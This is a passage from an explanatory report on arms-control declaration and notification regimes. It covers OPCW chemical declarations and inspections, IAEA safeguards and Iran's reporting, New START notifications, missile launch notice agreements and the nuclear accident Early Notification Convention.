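| Schedule 2: dangerous chemicals with some industrial use | Thiodiglycol | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times as much | 457 (229) | 42 |
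| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 400 (374) | 10 |
| Other chemical production facilities | Many solvents and pesticides | 200 tonnes in total, or 30 tonnes of one chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 4,617 (4,441) | 137 |

A state may also never hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in all, and a laboratory working on protection outside the state's one main facility may make at most 10 kg a year (OPCW 2007). The figure in the last row is lower for chemicals containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine because these elements occur in classic agents such as sarin (phosphorus and fluorine) and mustard agent (sulphur).

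At the 2024 pace, inspectors would need about two and a half years to visit every Schedule 1 site once, five and a half years for Schedule 2, and more than thirty years for each of the last two classes. That ordering makes sense for the first three classes but is harder to defend for the fourth, because a government preparing to make weapons in secret might well prefer a versatile plant that inspectors rarely visit.

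### One plant's paperwork

Suppose a British company makes ink with thiodiglycol, a solvent that chemists can also use to make mustard agent. Thiodiglycol is in part B of Schedule 2, where the declaration threshold is one tonne. According to *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), the UK government's guide for companies making declarations, declaration thresholds in this schedule are one tenth of the inspection thresholds, so the company could be inspected at ten tonnes.

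The company's stock records show that it began 2025 with 1 tonne, imported 13 tonnes from Germany and had 2 tonnes left in December. It therefore used 12 tonnes, which puts the plant above both thresholds.

Early in 2026 the company enters this figure in the online database of Britain's national authority. Every party must have such an authority to deal with the OPCW and collect the information the state has to declare. Britain's is part of the energy ministry and contacts about 350 organisations a year, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026). British law requires companies, universities and individuals to answer the authority's questions and let inspectors in.

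The authority combines the company's figure with the others it receives and sends the national declaration to the OPCW over a secure link. Declarations on past activity are due within 90 days of the end of the year, so the 12-tonne figure had to reach The Hague by 31 March 2026. The plant had also appeared in a forecast for 2025, due 60 days before the year began. The UK government tells a site that expects no declarable activity to state "categorically" that it does not intend to exceed the thresholds, rather than skip the forecast.

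The OPCW can now compare the British import with the German export. If Germany reports that 13 tonnes of thiodiglycol went to Britain, the two declarations agree. Often, though, declarations don't match. For 2023, the OPCW found discrepancies in 567 of the 807 declared transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals above the declaration threshold (70%). Many probably have ordinary causes, such as a shipment that left in December and arrived in January, so a single discrepancy is weak evidence that anyone has diverted chemicals.

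Inspectors may also visit the plant, with at least 48 hours' notice. In 2024 they went to 18% of the inspectable Schedule 2 sites, and these inspections took about 18 inspector-days on average, equivalent to six people for three days. They mainly check that the declaration is accurate and that the plant is doing nothing the treaty forbids. If the ink is one fifth thiodiglycol, 12 tonnes of the chemical should have made 60 tonnes of ink. If the sales ledger and the warehouse account for only 50 tonnes of ink, the manager has to explain where the other 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol went.

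Such visits depend heavily on records, since only six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 included sampling and chemical analysis. None of the 200 ended with what the OPCW calls an uncertainty, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention. In 108 inspections, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations. Because of mistakes in declarations, three teams visited plants that turned out not to be inspectable. The errors inspectors find in ordinary industry seem to be mostly clerical, unlike the gaps in Syria's stockpile declaration.

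This chain depends on national law, because a government can declare only what it can make companies tell it. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) reports that 192 of the 193 parties, all but Somalia, have a national authority. But 27 parties have either passed no law to carry out the treaty or not told the OPCW of one. Without such a law, an authority can ask an ink maker for its stock records but can't require it to provide them.

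### Adding nerve agents to the list

Lists of controlled chemicals go out of date. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed decades earlier. Using it was already illegal because the treaty bans any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. But no Novichok was on the treaty's schedules, so the strict Schedule 1 rules on production and declaration did not apply.

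Changing a schedule is easier than amending the treaty, which requires ratifications. A party proposes the change, the OPCW's head evaluates it and the Executive Council recommends whether to adopt it. If the Council favours the change and no party objects within 90 days, the change passes. Otherwise the full conference of the parties decides. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States made one proposal to list Novichoks, and Russia made another. The conference adopted both on 27 November 2019, adding several groups of Novichoks and a separate family of nerve agents called carbamates.

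The OPCW's head notified all parties on 10 December 2019, and the new entries became binding on them all 180 days later, on 7 June 2020. That was 27 months after the attack, which is fast for a treaty with 193 parties.

National law has moved far more slowly. By July 2025, the changes had taken effect in the law of 82 parties, according to the OPCW, and 12 more were working on it. The other 99 had either done nothing or not told the OPCW what they had done. Some countries copy the schedules into their own statutes, and their parliaments or ministries may then have to copy each change. Others refer directly to the treaty's annex, which can let an update apply automatically. Referring to the annex is better for a list that will change again.

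### Who files on time

According to the OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026), 69 states with something to declare for 2024 filed on time and 21 filed late. For 2025, 66 filed by the deadline of 31 March 2026, and more may still file late.

How late states file varies widely. Belgium and Iraq missed the 2025 deadline by one day, while Kuwait filed its 2024 declaration on 30 March 2026, a day short of a year late. The late filers also change from year to year. Of the 69 states that filed on time one year, ten did not the next, while seven that had been late did. Iran was one of the ten, and its deadline fell a month after American and Israeli attacks on it resumed. Ukraine, however, filed on time in both years despite being at war.

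States are more punctual with forecasts. Of the 37 that declared expected Schedule 2 or 3 activity for 2026, only two were late. Most of the 37 have sizeable chemical industries and presumably an official responsible for declarations.

The Executive Council tried to improve punctuality in November 2007. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2013) sets out what that decision asks of states:

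- All parties should meet the deadlines.
- A party that once declared no relevant industry, and now finds that it has some, should start filing.
- A party that declared relevant industry when it joined but has sent no annual declarations since should send them.
- A party that expects to be late should tell the OPCW as early as possible and explain why.

States have largely ignored the last request. About half of those that filed late for 2011 gave a reason, and most of these blamed the logistics of getting documents to The Hague. By the deadline for 2024, only Denmark had given warning of a late filing. No state asked the OPCW for help in 2012, although the decision invited them to.

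Punctuality has improved all the same, but the decision probably deserves only part of the credit. The OPCW's *Status Report on the Timely Submission by States Parties of Declarations* (2025) counts 47 late states for 2007 and still 39 for 2012. The number then fell to 22 for 2013 and reached a low of 8 for 2018. It jumped to 28 the following year, when the deadline fell at the start of the pandemic, and stood at 20 for 2023. (The series is not entirely solid: it gives 38 late states for 2011, where the 2013 report counted 28.)

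The decision probably didn't cause the improvement by itself, since the improvement took six years. From 2010, OPCW staff met individually with states that repeatedly missed the deadline, and by 2013 the organisation was setting up a secure electronic channel for declarations. Most of the late states that gave a reason had blamed delivery problems, so the channel is a plausible cause of the later drop in late declarations, though nobody seems to have tested this.

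On-time rates also fall as late declarations arrive. At the end of May 2025, the OPCW put the rate for 2024 at 83%, because 69 of the 83 declarations it had received were on time. Seven more states have filed since, which lowers the rate to 77%.

Nearly all parties have filed their first declaration on industry. Nine had not filed one at the end of 2012. By 2025 only Tonga had not, and its declaration had been due in July 2003.

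### What silence means

For 2024, the OPCW received declarations from 90 states with something to declare and nil declarations from 11. The other 92 parties sent nothing. Most of them probably had nothing to report, but the OPCW can't tell from a missing declaration whether a state has no chemical industry, has never looked for one or is hiding a plant.

States must file a declaration even if they have no chemical weapons, but they don't have to file the annual declaration on industry if they have nothing to declare. The OPCW partly makes up for this by checking on states that stop filing. In 2025 it contacted eight states that had declared activity for 2023 but had not filed since, to ask whether they still had anything to declare. This check misses states that have never filed, which are more worrying, particularly if they have no law that would let them question their own companies.

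The rules for individual Schedule 2 plants are better because a plant cannot avoid being declared by pausing for a year. A site that exceeded the threshold in any of the previous three years must still be declared even if it is now idle, and the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2022) has a note on nil declarations for such sites.

Requiring every party without relevant plants to file a nil declaration would take little work, since the declaration could be a single page. An official would also have to sign the claim that the country has no such plants. A careless or dishonest government could still file a false declaration, but the OPCW would then have a false statement to confront it with, rather than no statement at all.

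### Nuclear work without nuclear material

A standard safeguards agreement covers only nuclear material and the plants that handle it. A state does not have to declare a workshop that makes centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, as long as the workshop contains no uranium. So a state could build most of an enrichment programme before it had anything to declare.

The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA drew up after the failures in Iraq and North Korea, closes much of this gap for states that accept it. They must also declare:

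- research and development on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material, if the government funds, authorises or controls it;
- the manufacture of certain equipment, such as centrifuge rotors;
- every building on a nuclear site, including the canteen;
- uranium mines;
- exports of specified nuclear equipment;
- plans for the fuel cycle over the next ten years.

The first declaration is due within 180 days, and most updates are due every May. Centrifuge rotors must be declared no matter how few there are.

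Inspectors can check these declarations through the protocol's "complementary access" visits. They normally give 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site for another reason can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, which leaves little time to move machinery. They may look around, take environmental samples and examine records. The protocol does not let them check declarations "mechanistically or systematically", a condition that states wanted in order to prevent endless speculative searches. To visit a rotor workshop away from a nuclear site, for instance, inspectors need a question or inconsistency to resolve.

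Iran stopped applying its Additional Protocol in February 2021 and has since sent the IAEA no updated declarations and allowed no complementary access, according to the agency's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). The IAEA also lost access to Iran's centrifuge workshops that month, and it can no longer estimate how many centrifuges the country has.

### When a new plant becomes declarable

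Treaty drafters also have to decide when a state must declare an activity. Under the IAEA's original Code 3.1, a state had to send design information for a new facility "normally not later than 180 days" before nuclear material was due to arrive. Modified Code 3.1, which came out of the Board's 1992 response to Iraq's secret programme, requires the information as soon as the government decides to build the facility or authorises its construction.

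The two rules set deadlines several years apart for Fordow, an enrichment plant that Iran dug into a mountain near Qom. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, and four days later the American, British and French leaders announced that their intelligence services had found it. Iran said it had decided to build the plant in the second half of 2007, so its notice was about two years late under the modified rule. Under the old rule, the information would not have been due until around spring 2011, because uranium first reached Fordow late that year. Iran could therefore claim to have been more than a year early.

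Iran and the IAEA disagreed over which rule applied. Iran had accepted the modified version in 2003, but in March 2007 it announced that it was returning to the old one, arguing that its parliament had never ratified the change. The IAEA replied that the two sides had agreed on the rule and neither could undo it alone. The IAEA's argument is stronger, since Iran's safeguards agreement allows such arrangements to be changed only by agreement, and Iran had applied the new rule for four years without ratification. Satellite images also show construction at the site in 2006, when even by Iran's account the modified rule still applied.

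Iran's better argument was that Fordow was a backup for plants its enemies were threatening to bomb, and that declaring a plant early tells those enemies where it is. The United States did bomb Fordow in June 2025, but secrecy had not hidden the plant from foreign intelligence. The old rule's flaw is worse, because a government caught with a half-built enrichment plant can say it planned to declare it later, and nobody can prove otherwise. If the duty to declare starts with the decision to build, an undeclared construction site is already a breach when somebody finds it.

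### Iran's reporting in 2026

Iran applied the modified rule again under the 2015 nuclear deal but stopped on 23 February 2021. It has since publicly announced several new reactors without sending the IAEA early designs. In a June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's Board of Governors called the rule a legal obligation for Iran and stressed that Iran cannot amend or suspend its safeguards agreement on its own (IAEA, 2026).

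Iran has declared 22 nuclear facilities and one smaller location to the IAEA. After the attacks of June 2025, it passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. In the June 2026 reporting period, inspectors got into only the Bushehr power station, and Iran sent no information on the state of its other facilities. The IAEA's last estimate of Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, was 440.9 kg as of 13 June 2025.

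Iran told the IAEA in February 2026 that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The claim of impracticability has some merit, since it is hard to take inventory in a bombed tunnel. But Iran has also withheld reports on facilities that were not attacked.

Iran declared an enrichment plant in Isfahan on 12 June 2025. Inspectors were due to visit the next day, but Israel attacked that day. In November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026). Inspectors can verify little from a declaration without a location, a design or a visit.

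The Board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025, over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several sites. IAEA rules require the Board to report such a finding to the Security Council. It delayed the report to give Iran time to change course, according to a UK government statement (2026). In September 2026 the Board voted to report Iran, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions, according to Al-Monitor (2026). Russia, China and Niger voted against. Two months later, according to Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*, the IAEA had visited Bushehr once more but no other facility, and it still could not rule out that Iran had diverted declared material, though this is not evidence that Iran did so.

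### Where to set the threshold

A low threshold creates a lot of work for industry and inspectors. Britain's authority deals with about 350 organisations a year, but in 2025 they produced 76 declarations for individual plants in the four chemical classes. Most of the other organisations supply small figures for national totals. The OPCW's queue for visits to ordinary chemical plants is already more than thirty years long. If the parties halved the 30-tonne threshold for Schedule 3, they would learn of more plants but inspect hardly any of them.

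A high threshold is easy to evade. The ink maker could divide its 12 tonnes among thirteen workshops in different towns, each using slightly more than 900 kg, and none would be declarable, because the treaty defines a plant site as one or more plants in one place under one operational control. Similarly, two plants that each made 29 tonnes of phosgene would not be declarable, although they made 58 tonnes between them. A company could also avoid declaration by diluting a chemical. The OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2013) includes guidelines on concentrations below which some Schedule 2 mixtures need no declaration. These spare many harmless users of weak mixtures, but an evader could also use them to work out how far to dilute.

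National totals are the best defence against splitting. Each party must report how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it trades with other countries, and Britain collects these figures from companies however small the quantity. The thirteen workshops would not appear on the list of plants, but their 13 tonnes of imports would still be counted in the British total and in Germany's exports. The Additional Protocol has a similar rule for uranium that is not yet pure enough for full safeguards. A state must declare any location with more than ten tonnes. It must also add up its smaller stores of more than one tonne each, and declare the total if it exceeds ten tonnes.

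Totals help only if someone reconciles them. With 70% of the larger chemical transfers showing discrepancies, those caused by evasion could go unnoticed among the clerical errors. Correcting the trade figures would probably do more against splitting than lowering the threshold would, without adding plants to the inspectors' list.

The two-level system for Schedule 2 also seems sound. The threshold for declaring a site can be low because a declaration takes little work. Inspections take much more, so inspectors concentrate on the half of declared sites that handle at least ten times that threshold. Thresholds in tonnes are suited to finding a state that is preparing for war, but they would miss a group like Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a few kilograms of impure sarin. Police and export controls have to deal with quantities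 that small.

More inspections would let the parties keep thresholds low without making them meaningless. The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic, and in March the UK government (2026) supported returning to that number. If all 41 extra inspections went to the catch-all class, inspectors would visit each plant in it about once every 25 years.

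## Advance notice of missile launches and changes to forces

Notice of a missile test has to arrive before the launch. An intercontinental missile flies between Russia and the United States in about half an hour, and a government that detects one has only part of that time to decide whether it is under attack. The two countries therefore send these notices directly to each other, over a link they built for the purpose, instead of through a depositary.

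### The centres and their link

In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and the officer who handled the alarm, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate it. A group led by the American senators Sam Nunn and John Warner was already urging both governments to set up centres to watch around the clock for incidents that could lead to nuclear war. The senators also wanted the centres to discuss each side's nuclear doctrine (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, 2023), but the negotiators settled for a narrower role.

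Under the resulting agreement, *Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987), each country opened a centre in its capital. The American one is in the State Department and the Russian one in the Ministry of Defence, and both began work on 1 April 1988. Their main job is to pass on the notices that other agreements require. They do not manage crises, since heads of government have the hotline for that.

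The two sides agree on the content and format of these notices in advance. *Protocol I to the Agreement* (1987) also allows either centre to send other messages as a gesture of goodwill, and keeps the traffic confidential unless both sides decide otherwise. A second protocol provided for two satellite circuits and identical fax machines at both ends. The machines encrypted each page with random data from floppy disks, and each government delivered the keys through its embassy. (The centres have since replaced the faxes with file transfers.)

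American technicians staff the line 24 hours a day, translate each message as it arrives and send it to the agencies that need it. The two centres test the link every two hours. Because the formats are fixed, staff do not need a minister's approval for each notice. This saves time and allows routine messages to continue when ministers are barely speaking.

Two incidents suggest why the route a notice takes matters. When the United States raised its military alert level on 11 September 2001, the Pentagon's link to the Russian military was down, and the deputy secretary of state used the centre to tell Moscow that the alert was not directed at Russia. In 1995, Norway told the Russian foreign ministry that it was about to launch a research rocket, but the notice never reached the crews running the early-warning system. President Boris Yeltsin and his commanders spent several minutes considering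 whether to activate their nuclear briefcases.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov think a notice sent through the Russian centre would have prevented the 1995 alarm. That seems likely, since the centre is inside the defence ministry, but nobody has established why the foreign ministry's notice did not get through. Gottemoeller was the chief American negotiator of New START, which relied on the centres, so she is not a neutral judge of them. She and Zhukov concede that there is little public evidence on whether the centres have prevented a war.

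### A missile leaves the factory

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To check these limits, each side needed to know what weapons the other had and where they were, so the treaty required notice of nearly every change to either. The U.S. Department of Defense publishes the numbered forms that the two sides used for these notices.

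Format 9 required notice at least 48 hours before solid-fuelled missiles left a factory. For example, if the Russian plant at Votkinsk had planned to ship a new missile at noon on 10 June 2022, Russia would have had to notify the United States by noon on 8 June. The form gave the missile type, the number leaving, each missile's unique identifier, the factory's name and coordinates, and the date of exit.

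The early deadline gave the United States time to watch the factory by satellite and confirm that a missile had left. Each form also carried a running number for the year, so a gap would show that a message had gone missing. If an entry was unclear, the receiving side could ask about it and the sender had to reply.

After the missile reached its base, Russia had five days to send another form, Format 3, listing the missile's identifier, its new location and the new total there. Other events had their own deadlines.

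| Event | When notice was due |
|---|---|
| A solid-fuelled missile leaves a factory | At least 48 hours before |
| Most other changes to the database, except warhead numbers | Within 5 days after |
| Destruction or conversion of a missile, launcher or bomber | 30 days before the work starts, then within 5 days of its start and of its end |
| A major exercise with heavy bombers (one a year) | 14 days before |
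| An inspection team arrives | At least 32 hours before |

Every six months, each side also sent a complete new set of official data, which the other could compare with its own running tally. Between these exchanges, individual notices kept the database current, except for warhead numbers, which the sides updated only every six months.

Inspectors could also check the database against the missiles they found at a base. Within four hours of landing in Russia, an American team named the base it wanted to see, and Russia had to get it there within 24 hours. If the team found the Votkinsk missile at a base other than the one listed in the database, or a missile whose identifier was not in the database, Russia would have had to explain the discrepancy.

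This made it easier to test whether a declaration was complete, because a single unlisted missile at a declared base would have been evidence of a violation. The method would not have detected a missile that Russia had built in secret and kept away from every declared base. However, Russia would also have had to hide the factory and the crews, which would have been difficult.

By 1 February 2023 the two sides had exchanged 25,449 notifications, or about six a day since the treaty took effect, and carried out 328 inspections.

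### How New START's notices stopped

New START notices outlasted the treaty's inspections, which the United States and Russia halted in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. The notices continued even after Russia invaded Ukraine. According to figures from the American centre, Russia sent 891 in 2022, up from 677 the year before, and the United States sent 1,182.

On 21 February 2023, President Vladimir Putin announced that Russia was suspending its participation in New START. Before Russia would resume, he wanted the United States to end its support for Ukraine and bring Britain and France into arms control talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*. He also argued that Russia could not let Americans inspect its nuclear sites while they openly sought its defeat, according to the Los Angeles Times article *A half-century of U.S.-Russian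 arms control ends* (2026). Russia said it would keep to the treaty's numerical limits.

The next data exchange was to describe each side's forces on 1 March. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), an independent research project, notes that the State Department's published totals that spring had "Not provided" in the Russian column. The United States published its own totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, but declined to give Russia the detailed update.

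The United States kept sending its daily notices for about three months, hoping Russia would return, and stopped on 1 June 2023. The U.S. State Department (2025) calls this a lawful countermeasure, which in international law means withholding something owed to a state because that state has broken its own obligations. The United States described the step as reversible, but did not resume its notices because Russia did not resume its own.

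New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but the White House spokeswoman knew of no such agreement, as Tandon reported in *Trump urges new nuclear treaty after Russia agreement ends* (2026). A promise to keep to the limits would have been hard to check, because satellites can count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control experts, had warned that without notices and inspections each side would grow less confident about the other's warheads.

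### Why launch notices continued

In March 2023 the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said that Russia had stopped all forms of notification under New START. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia would still announce its missile launches because a separate 1988 agreement required it to. In June the United States also stopped its New START notifications but continued to announce launches under the 1988 agreement. In August 2026, six months after New START expired, the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) still described both countries as fulfilling the 1988 agreement.

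One reason is that the legal duty to give notice comes from the 1988 agreement, *Notifications of Launches of Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Submarine-Launched Ballistic Missiles*, which has no end date and which a party can leave only with 12 months' notice. New START also required launch notices, but by referring to the 1988 agreement, and the older duty still applied when New START stopped working.

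The notices also reveal little. Each side must give the other at least 24 hours' warning of the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. For a launch from a submarine, it need only name a sea or a quarter of an ocean. The sender decides how large an impact area to declare, and the notice stays valid for four days, so a crew can postpone the test within that period without sending another. A government learns far less from such a notice than from a New START form that gives the identifier and location of a particular missile.

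Most importantly, launch notices protect the country that sends them. If Russia tested a missile without warning, American officers might mistake it for an attack, and Russia would be the target of any response. TASS's *Russia, US should maintain exchange of ICBM launch notifications* (2026) reports that Igor Korotchenko, a Russian military analyst, made a similar argument on the day New START expired. He said that prior notice lets early-warning crews simply track a test, with less risk of mistaking it for a nuclear attack.

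Most of New START's other notices existed to help the receiver verify the sender's compliance, especially in combination with inspections (U.S. State Department, 2023). By 2023 there had been no inspections for three years, so the notices had already lost part of their value.

The United States also said in 2023 that it would keep sending notices under a 1989 agreement on exercises. The agreement's text, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, requires each side to give at least 14 days' notice of one major exercise involving heavy bombers each year. The evidence that these notices continue is older than the evidence that launch notices do.

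### The Hague Code of Conduct

The Hague Code of Conduct extends launch notices well beyond the two largest nuclear powers. Its subscribing states make a political commitment to file a yearly declaration of their missile policies and to announce missile and space launches in advance. NTI explains that the Code covers space rockets because they use much the same technology as ballistic missiles. Austria is the central contact and runs the online platform where governments post their filings, but the Code does not provide for inspections.

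The Code had 145 subscribing states in August 2026, about three quarters of the world's governments. Five of the nine nuclear-armed states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and India) belong, but China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea do not. Iran, which has one of the largest missile forces in the Middle East, does not belong either. The Code therefore does not cover several of the governments whose launches other countries would most like to know about.

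Subscribers share their filings only with one another, so outsiders cannot easily calculate how many file each year. A rate for launch notices would be especially hard to interpret, because the Code sets no firm deadline and does not define precisely which launches count. Message counts from the American centre give a partial picture. The centre sent 46 Hague Code messages in 2017 and 114 in 2022. It recorded no incoming messages in 2017 or 2018, but 61 to 69 a year from 2020 to 2022. The scheme seems to be getting more use, although these figures do not measure how many launches went unannounced.

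China's absence became a point of dispute in July 2026, when China tested a submarine-launched missile over the Pacific. The missile came down about 300 km east of Tonga, according to Taiwanese sources. China had warned several countries, and Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed that they were told beforehand. The US State Department complained that the notice came only a few hours before the launch and gave too little detail.

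On 11 August, at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the United States and forty other governments called for at least 24 hours' notice of such launches. They wanted each notice to give the general class of missile, the launch window, the launch area and the planned direction. China's ambassador rejected the statement as "political". He said China had given some notices voluntarily, and that neither this practice nor the Code required it to give more.

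### Fear of a false alarm

Notices may survive when each side fears a false alarm more than it values secrecy. The events of 2023 are good evidence for this. The two governments kept the notices that prevent false alarms and dropped most of the others, even though both kinds went through the same centres during the same dispute.

India and Pakistan have also agreed to announce missile tests to each other. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium still counted the agreement as operational in August 2026, after the two countries had fought in May 2025. Pakistan has not joined the Hague Code, but it does notify India, the neighbour most likely to mistake a Pakistani test for an attack.

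Russia stopped sending New START's notices when it wanted to put pressure on the United States over Ukraine. Secrecy does not explain the decision very well, because Russia had good reasons to hide the movements of its nuclear forces throughout 2022, when it was at war and threatening the West, and it still sent more notices than in 2021. Withholding the notices was a fairly safe way to apply pressure, since the United States lost information and Russia ran little immediate risk, whereas withholding launch notices would have endangered both countries.

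Whether notices continued also depended on their legal basis. New START required each side to report when a heavy bomber visited another location for more than 24 hours. These notices stopped along with the rest because they had no separate agreement, even though a nuclear-capable bomber arriving at a foreign airfield could well cause alarm. The United States kept sending notices of exercises, which were covered by their own agreement.

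Some notices continue even when they don't prevent alarm. From 2017 to 2022 the American centre sent and received seven messages every year under the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear explosions, although neither country was conducting any. These messages probably continued because they took almost no effort and gave neither side much leverage.

The explanation fits China least well. China has a launch-notice agreement with Russia, so it evidently sees some value in the practice, and it gave several countries a short warning in July 2026. But it has not accepted a standing duty to notify the United States, even though a false alarm there would be at least as dangerous. Secrecy may be part of the reason, since a full day's notice would give American ships and aircraft time to get into position and collect data on the missile. Russia accepts that risk,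 however. China may also want to avoid appearing to join an arms control process it has long refused to enter.

A notice is therefore likely to survive a crisis if stopping it would endanger the government that sends it. Negotiators can improve the odds by putting such notices in a separate agreement with no end date, so that the notices do not depend on a larger bargain about weapons. This would not persuade a government that prefers to decide case by case whether to give notice. In November 2026 the American, Russian and Chinese leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

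## Notices about nuclear accidents, space objects and genetic material

Governments keep sending missile launch notices partly because doing so protects them. Notices about reactor accidents, satellites and deep-sea samples mostly help other countries, and sending one can embarrass a government, expose it to a claim for damages or require it to share future profits. The government that must send the notice also tends to learn the facts from somebody else, such as a power company, a satellite operator or the scientists on a research ship.

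### The Soviet silence after Chernobyl

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded in the early hours of 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn other countries. On the morning of 28 April, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish power station more than 1,000 km away, and the staff worked out that the contamination had come from outside. When Swedish diplomats asked Moscow, Soviet officials denied that there had been an accident. That evening, nearly three days after the explosion, the government admitted it in a statement of a few sentences on Soviet television.

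The delay mattered because iodine tablets, which stop the thyroid from absorbing radioactive iodine, work best shortly before exposure or within a few hours of it. Poland began giving iodine to children on 29 April, after the cloud had arrived.

No treaty specifically required the Soviet Union to report the Chernobyl accident. The IAEA's 1985 reporting guidelines were voluntary. Governments adopted the binding Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident on 26 September 1986, five months after the explosion, and it entered into force a month later. It has 136 parties, four of them international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

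### What a state must report, and to whom

The text, in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), requires a notice if an accident meets all of these conditions:

- it involves a reactor, a fuel plant, a waste facility or another activity on the convention's list;
- radioactive material has escaped or is likely to escape;
- the release has crossed a border or may do so;
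- it could matter for radiological safety in another state.

The state must then notify the countries that are or may be affected, and the IAEA, "forthwith". This first notice covers only the nature of the accident, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must "promptly" follow with more detail, including the cause, the size and make-up of the release, the weather, radiation readings, and any steps to protect people nearby. It need only give the information it has at that point, but must add to it as the emergency develops. This split is sensible because a government that had to explain the cause first could use the investigation as an excuse for saying nothing.

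The head of the IAEA is the convention's depositary. The agency receives accident notices and must immediately pass them on to the parties, its own members and any other state at risk. It also keeps the list of national contact points. The convention does not let the IAEA decide that a government must give notice. An affected party can ask for more information, and the state with the accident must answer promptly "as far as is reasonably practicable". If the two governments disagree about what the convention required, either can seek arbitration or go to the International Court of Justice, but only after a year of trying to settle the matter. A state can opt out of both when it joins, as Egypt did, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (2022), a list of the parties' declarations.

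The convention's list covers the reactors of nuclear submarines but not accidents with nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have said they are ready to voluntarily report accidents not on the list if the effects may cross a border.

### Who judges the trigger

The convention sets no radiation level at which a release becomes significant for another country. The government where the accident happens therefore makes the first judgement, when it knows little and has good reason to hope the release is minor. Critics have long, and fairly, seen this as the convention's main weakness. In 1979 about half of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but the containment building held and little radioactivity escaped. Neighbouring countries would want to hear about a similar accident at once, but the government concerned could argue that it owed them no notice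 because nothing significant was likely to reach them.

In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive product of reactor fuel. No government reported an accident. Scientists who traced the cloud pointed to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses used fuel at its Mayak complex, but Russia denied that Mayak was the source. The levels over most of Europe were too low to harm anyone, so even if Mayak was responsible, Russia might not have been required to notify other countries.

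The best defence of the rule is that only the home state has instruments inside the plant, and that a fixed radiation level would force it to wait for measurements. A better trigger would be the government's own decision to protect its public. Under a 1987 decision of what is now the European Union, a member must notify the others once it decides on widespread measures to protect its public from a radiological emergency. Soviet authorities began evacuating Pripyat, the town next to Chernobyl, on the afternoon of 27 April. Under the European rule, they would have had to notify other states by then, more than a day before the television statement.

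### How the convention has worked

Few accidents since 1986 have come close to requiring notification, so we could learn little from the share that states reported. The largest was at Fukushima in March 2011. Japan began reporting to the IAEA on the day of the earthquake, but the agency struggled to get information from the Japanese contact point during the first days. Communication improved after the agency's head, Yukiya Amano, flew to Tokyo and liaison staff followed. Part of the problem was inside Japan, where the prime minister complained that television had reported an explosion about an hour before the plant's owner told his office.

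Amano said the arrangements made after Chernobyl reflected "the realities of the 1980s" and wanted to update them, according to Diplomatic Courier's *Fukushima, Chernobyl, and UN-Sponsored Nuclear Safety Reforms*. Later that year, the IAEA's members asked it to publish its own analysis of how an emergency might develop, which goes further than forwarding the information the state sends.

Governments now also report events well below the convention's trigger. On 1 January 2024, a strong earthquake struck Japan's Noto peninsula. Just over an hour later, the IAEA received a message through its online reporting system that six nuclear plants might be affected, according to an article reposted by Energy Jobline. Inspections found nothing wrong. Reporting such events early takes little effort and keeps officials at both ends in practice.

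War can disrupt the notification system. Each party must keep a contact point available at all times, but the IAEA (2026) told its Board that in March 2026, during the attacks on Iran, its emergency centre tried to reach the Iranian nuclear regulator and got no response. The agency had no sign at that point that anyone had hit a nuclear site, and radiation in neighbouring countries was normal, so no accident notice was overdue. If there had been a release, though, the first news might again have come from a neighbour's detectors.

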